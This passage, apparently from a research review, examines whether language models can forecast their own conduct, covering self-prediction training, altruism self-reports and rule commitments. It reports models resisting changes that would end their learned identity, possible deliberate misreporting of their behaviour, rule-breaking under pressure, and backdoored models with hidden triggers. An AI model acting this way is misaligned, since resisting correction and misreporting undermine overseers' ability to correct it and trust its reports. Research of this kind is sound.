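The three stronger models were not measurably better at forecasting themselves. On the four tests that allow a fair comparison, their bare self-forecasts beat the smaller models' by 0.02, with a margin of error of about ±0.15. With the exact questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.32. The tests could therefore have missed a moderate improvement. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to have better bare self-forecasts (a correlation of 0.48), but with so few entries that could be chance.

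### Training a model to predict itself

The recent argument about self-knowledge in models goes back to Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they fine-tuned a model (trained it further on new examples) to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on the first one's behavioral data. The first model still predicted its own behavior better than the second did, which suggested that it was using information unavailable to an outside observer.

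A rival explanation for better self-prediction is that a model resembles itself more than any other model does. If it predicts another model's reply partly by working out its own, its predictions will be most accurate for models like itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research that found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would produce. The paper's own interpretation is that models do predict themselves better, but that this doesn't show any awareness of their own processing.

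Later attempts to find an advantage in self-prediction have had mixed results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict how one of them would change its answers when the question changed. Both models were trained on the same data, and the other model predicted the target's changes as well as the target itself did.

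Blandfort and Pawar repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four models and got the same large gains in predicting single replies. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next reply, such as the second word, rose from 46 to 74 percent. But the correlation between its bare self-forecasts and its behavior on the tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting one's next reply is apparently a different skill from knowing how often one gives in to pressure, so Binder and colleagues' result can be correct and still be weak evidence about forecasts of conduct.

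Training directly on rates worked better. Blandfort and Pawar gave models examples of how often they had answered yes to various kinds of question. For one tendency, the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its actual behavior rose from 0.46 to 0.93 on kinds of question it hadn't trained on. But the training also shifted the tendency itself by about 27 points, so the rates Llama had learned from were out of date. The gains also didn't carry over reliably to other tests. Forecasting can change people's conduct too, though the average effect in research on voters and donors was much smaller.

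A different kind of training does seem to bring out specific information. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, started with copies of one model that they or others had fine-tuned to behave oddly under a narrow condition. One copy, for example, replied in French whenever a rare code word appeared. When asked in general terms about its habits, such a model tends to give the stock reply that it is helpful and harmless.

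One method identifies the pattern of internal activity that separates the odd training examples from ordinary text. It then trains a small add-on that keeps this pattern active while the model answers questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" With the add-on, models described the hidden behavior in all seven cases. An earlier method, which trains one add-on for use on many models, was almost perfect in some cases but consistently named the wrong behavior in others.

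This is the best evidence that a model can hold information about its own conduct that ordinary questions don't reveal. Kutsyk and Zieliński also report that the answers predicted broader misconduct that wasn't obvious from the training examples. But the method requires access to the model's internals and its training data. It was also used to find a single distinct habit that someone had trained into the model, which is easier to name than a tendency to lie 30 percent of the time. Every copy came from the same base model, Qwen3-14B.

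### Can 65.6 be subtracted from 77.5?

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested 24 models and reported that their self-reported altruism was 77.5 percent, but they acted altruistically 65.6 percent of the time. For 18 of the 24, self-reported altruism exceeded observed altruism by at least 5 percentage points.

The two percentages measure different things. The first comes from a questionnaire with 15 statements about altruism, which each model rated from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.65, and Andric converted it to a percentage:

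(5.65 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 77.5 percent.

The second measure is the share of choices, across 17 scenarios, in which a model picked the option that helped someone else. In one scenario, the model could either keep all of $100 or donate all of it.

Treating a self-rating of 5.65 as a prediction of generosity in 77.5 percent of these scenarios is arbitrary. Dividing the rating by 7 would have been just as natural, and would have given 81 percent and a gap of 15 points instead of the 12 Andric reports. The gap would also have widened with harder scenarios and closed with easier ones, even if the models had described themselves the same way. People's ratings of their own honesty have the same problem.

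The choices are also a doubtful measure of the models' own altruism. To discourage evasive answers, Andric told each model that it was advising a friend, so the models were recommending sacrifices to somebody else. In a pilot with a third, balanced option, every model chose that option every time, but the study itself forced a choice between the two extremes. Each scenario also counts for nearly 6 points of the score, more than the 5-point margin within which Andric calls a model well calibrated.

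Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose somewhat more generously. The correlation was 0.36 regardless of how the ratings are converted, but with 24 models it could be chance. Andric proposes that future tests have models predict their own behavior in the same setting, which would make the difference between predicted and actual behavior meaningful. Blandfort and Pawar's design does this and also asks about AI agents in general, which Andric's study did not.

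### When a model's statements do predict its behavior

Other questionnaires have done no better than Andric's. Because human personality scales might not suit machines, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built one from habits that only AI models have, such as adding needless disclaimers. The models' answers correlated only 0.09 with how 151 people rated their actual replies, though the correlation for verbosity was 0.40. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models picked their own typical behavior from a list for 23 kinds of situation. The models were right 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

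Some 2026 studies are more favorable to models' forecasts of their own conduct. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Slama and colleagues found that models' stated preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Advice and refusals may be the easiest conduct to predict because they are short replies that express a preference, much like the original statements.

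*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that models state with the decisions they make. In the most capable models, a single underlying estimate explained the answers to 16 different prompts very well, and the stated probabilities were fairly good measures of it. This is consistency between a model's statements and decisions about the same case, which doesn't require the model to have any information about its own habits.

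*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives more direct evidence of self-knowledge. A model's explanations of its own answers helped predict its later answers more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. The objection to Binder and colleagues' result also applies here, since a model similar to the target might have explained the target's answers almost as well.

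Commitments have a better record. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) tested three models as agents that had to follow rules. Before the test, every agent in every run committed strongly to following them. Under pressure, agents broke the rules in 2.9 to 6.2 percent of runs. This overestimate was much smaller than the students' 40 points for daffodils. But like the unanimous answers of Greenwald and colleagues' students, the commitments did not distinguish the runs that would fail from the rest.

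### Models compared with people

People and models both forecast better conduct for themselves than for their peers. The difference is 15 points for models, smaller than the 20 to 27 points for people in voting, cooperation and buying daffodils. For both people and models, forecasts about others are sometimes more accurate only because they are less flattering.

People and AI models differ in how well their self-forecasts predict their behavior. Students' forecasts of their own voting correlated 0.51 with whether they voted, and a peer needed five facts from the student to predict nearly as well. The closest equivalent for models is the correlation, across models, between how much of a trait a model claims and how much it shows, which Contreras found to be 0.09. Students can remember past elections, but a model usually begins each conversation without any record of earlier ones, and its main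 source for answering may be what it has read about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar think so, because the models' answers agreed more with each other than with each model's own behavior.

Models also seem to project their own performance onto others. When they saw the exact exam questions and forecast how another, named model would do, their forecasts fitted their own results (0.28) better than the other model's (0.21). People also appear to start from themselves when they predict strangers. Blandfort and Pawar don't count the models' result as self-knowledge, because a model partly answers a question just by reading it, whoever the forecast is about.

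"Others" means something somewhat different for a model than for a student. A student forecasting her classmates has met them, and they will face the same collection box. A model has only read about "capable AI agents in general", but these agents are much more alike than classmates are, because companies train them on similar text in similar ways. A generic forecast can therefore be a good forecast of the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar scored the generic forecasts against each model's own behavior, so the errors don't show exactly how wrong the models were about AI agents as a group. Some studies use humans as the others. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models "Do people report?" and "Do you report?", and a gap between those answers could reflect a real difference between people and machines.

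It is also uncertain what "self" refers to when an AI system forecasts its own conduct. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models given false identities favored those identities over their true ones. If the word "you" mainly evokes a name or role, a model asked what "you" would do may describe that role more than its own past behavior.

That makes training a more natural explanation of the flattering shift than motive. Companies train assistants to give replies that people approve of, such as "I would never blackmail anyone", but this training doesn't check the replies against what the model does. The explanation fits the uniform zeros on the forbidden-tool test and the drop to zero once the wording made the conduct sound bad. But a wish to look good would produce the same pattern, and Blandfort and Pawar say their tests can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate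 misreporting. A model's motives would also have to come from its training, so the two explanations partly overlap.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) offers some indirect support for training as the cause. The researchers trained models to answer questions about their own behavior in a role separate from the assistant's, and rewarded only answers that matched what the assistant had done. Separating the roles made the answers more accurate, as one would expect if training a model to be an agreeable assistant makes its self-reports less accurate.

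Models' flattering descriptions of themselves may also change their conduct. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models on statements about what the models are, for example that a model is its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). The statements didn't mention preferences or actions. Afterward, the models more often rejected changes that would end whatever they had learned to identify with. For models trained to identify with their weights, the rejection rate rose by 45 points. If training on descriptions can change conduct in this way, some of what models say about their good conduct may become true because they learned to say it.

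A more direct test would ask the same model Blandfort and Pawar's two questions before and after it is trained as an assistant. If the 15-point difference appears only afterward, the assistant training produced it. If it is already there, it more likely came from the text the model first learned from, which includes writing by many people who thought themselves more honest than others.
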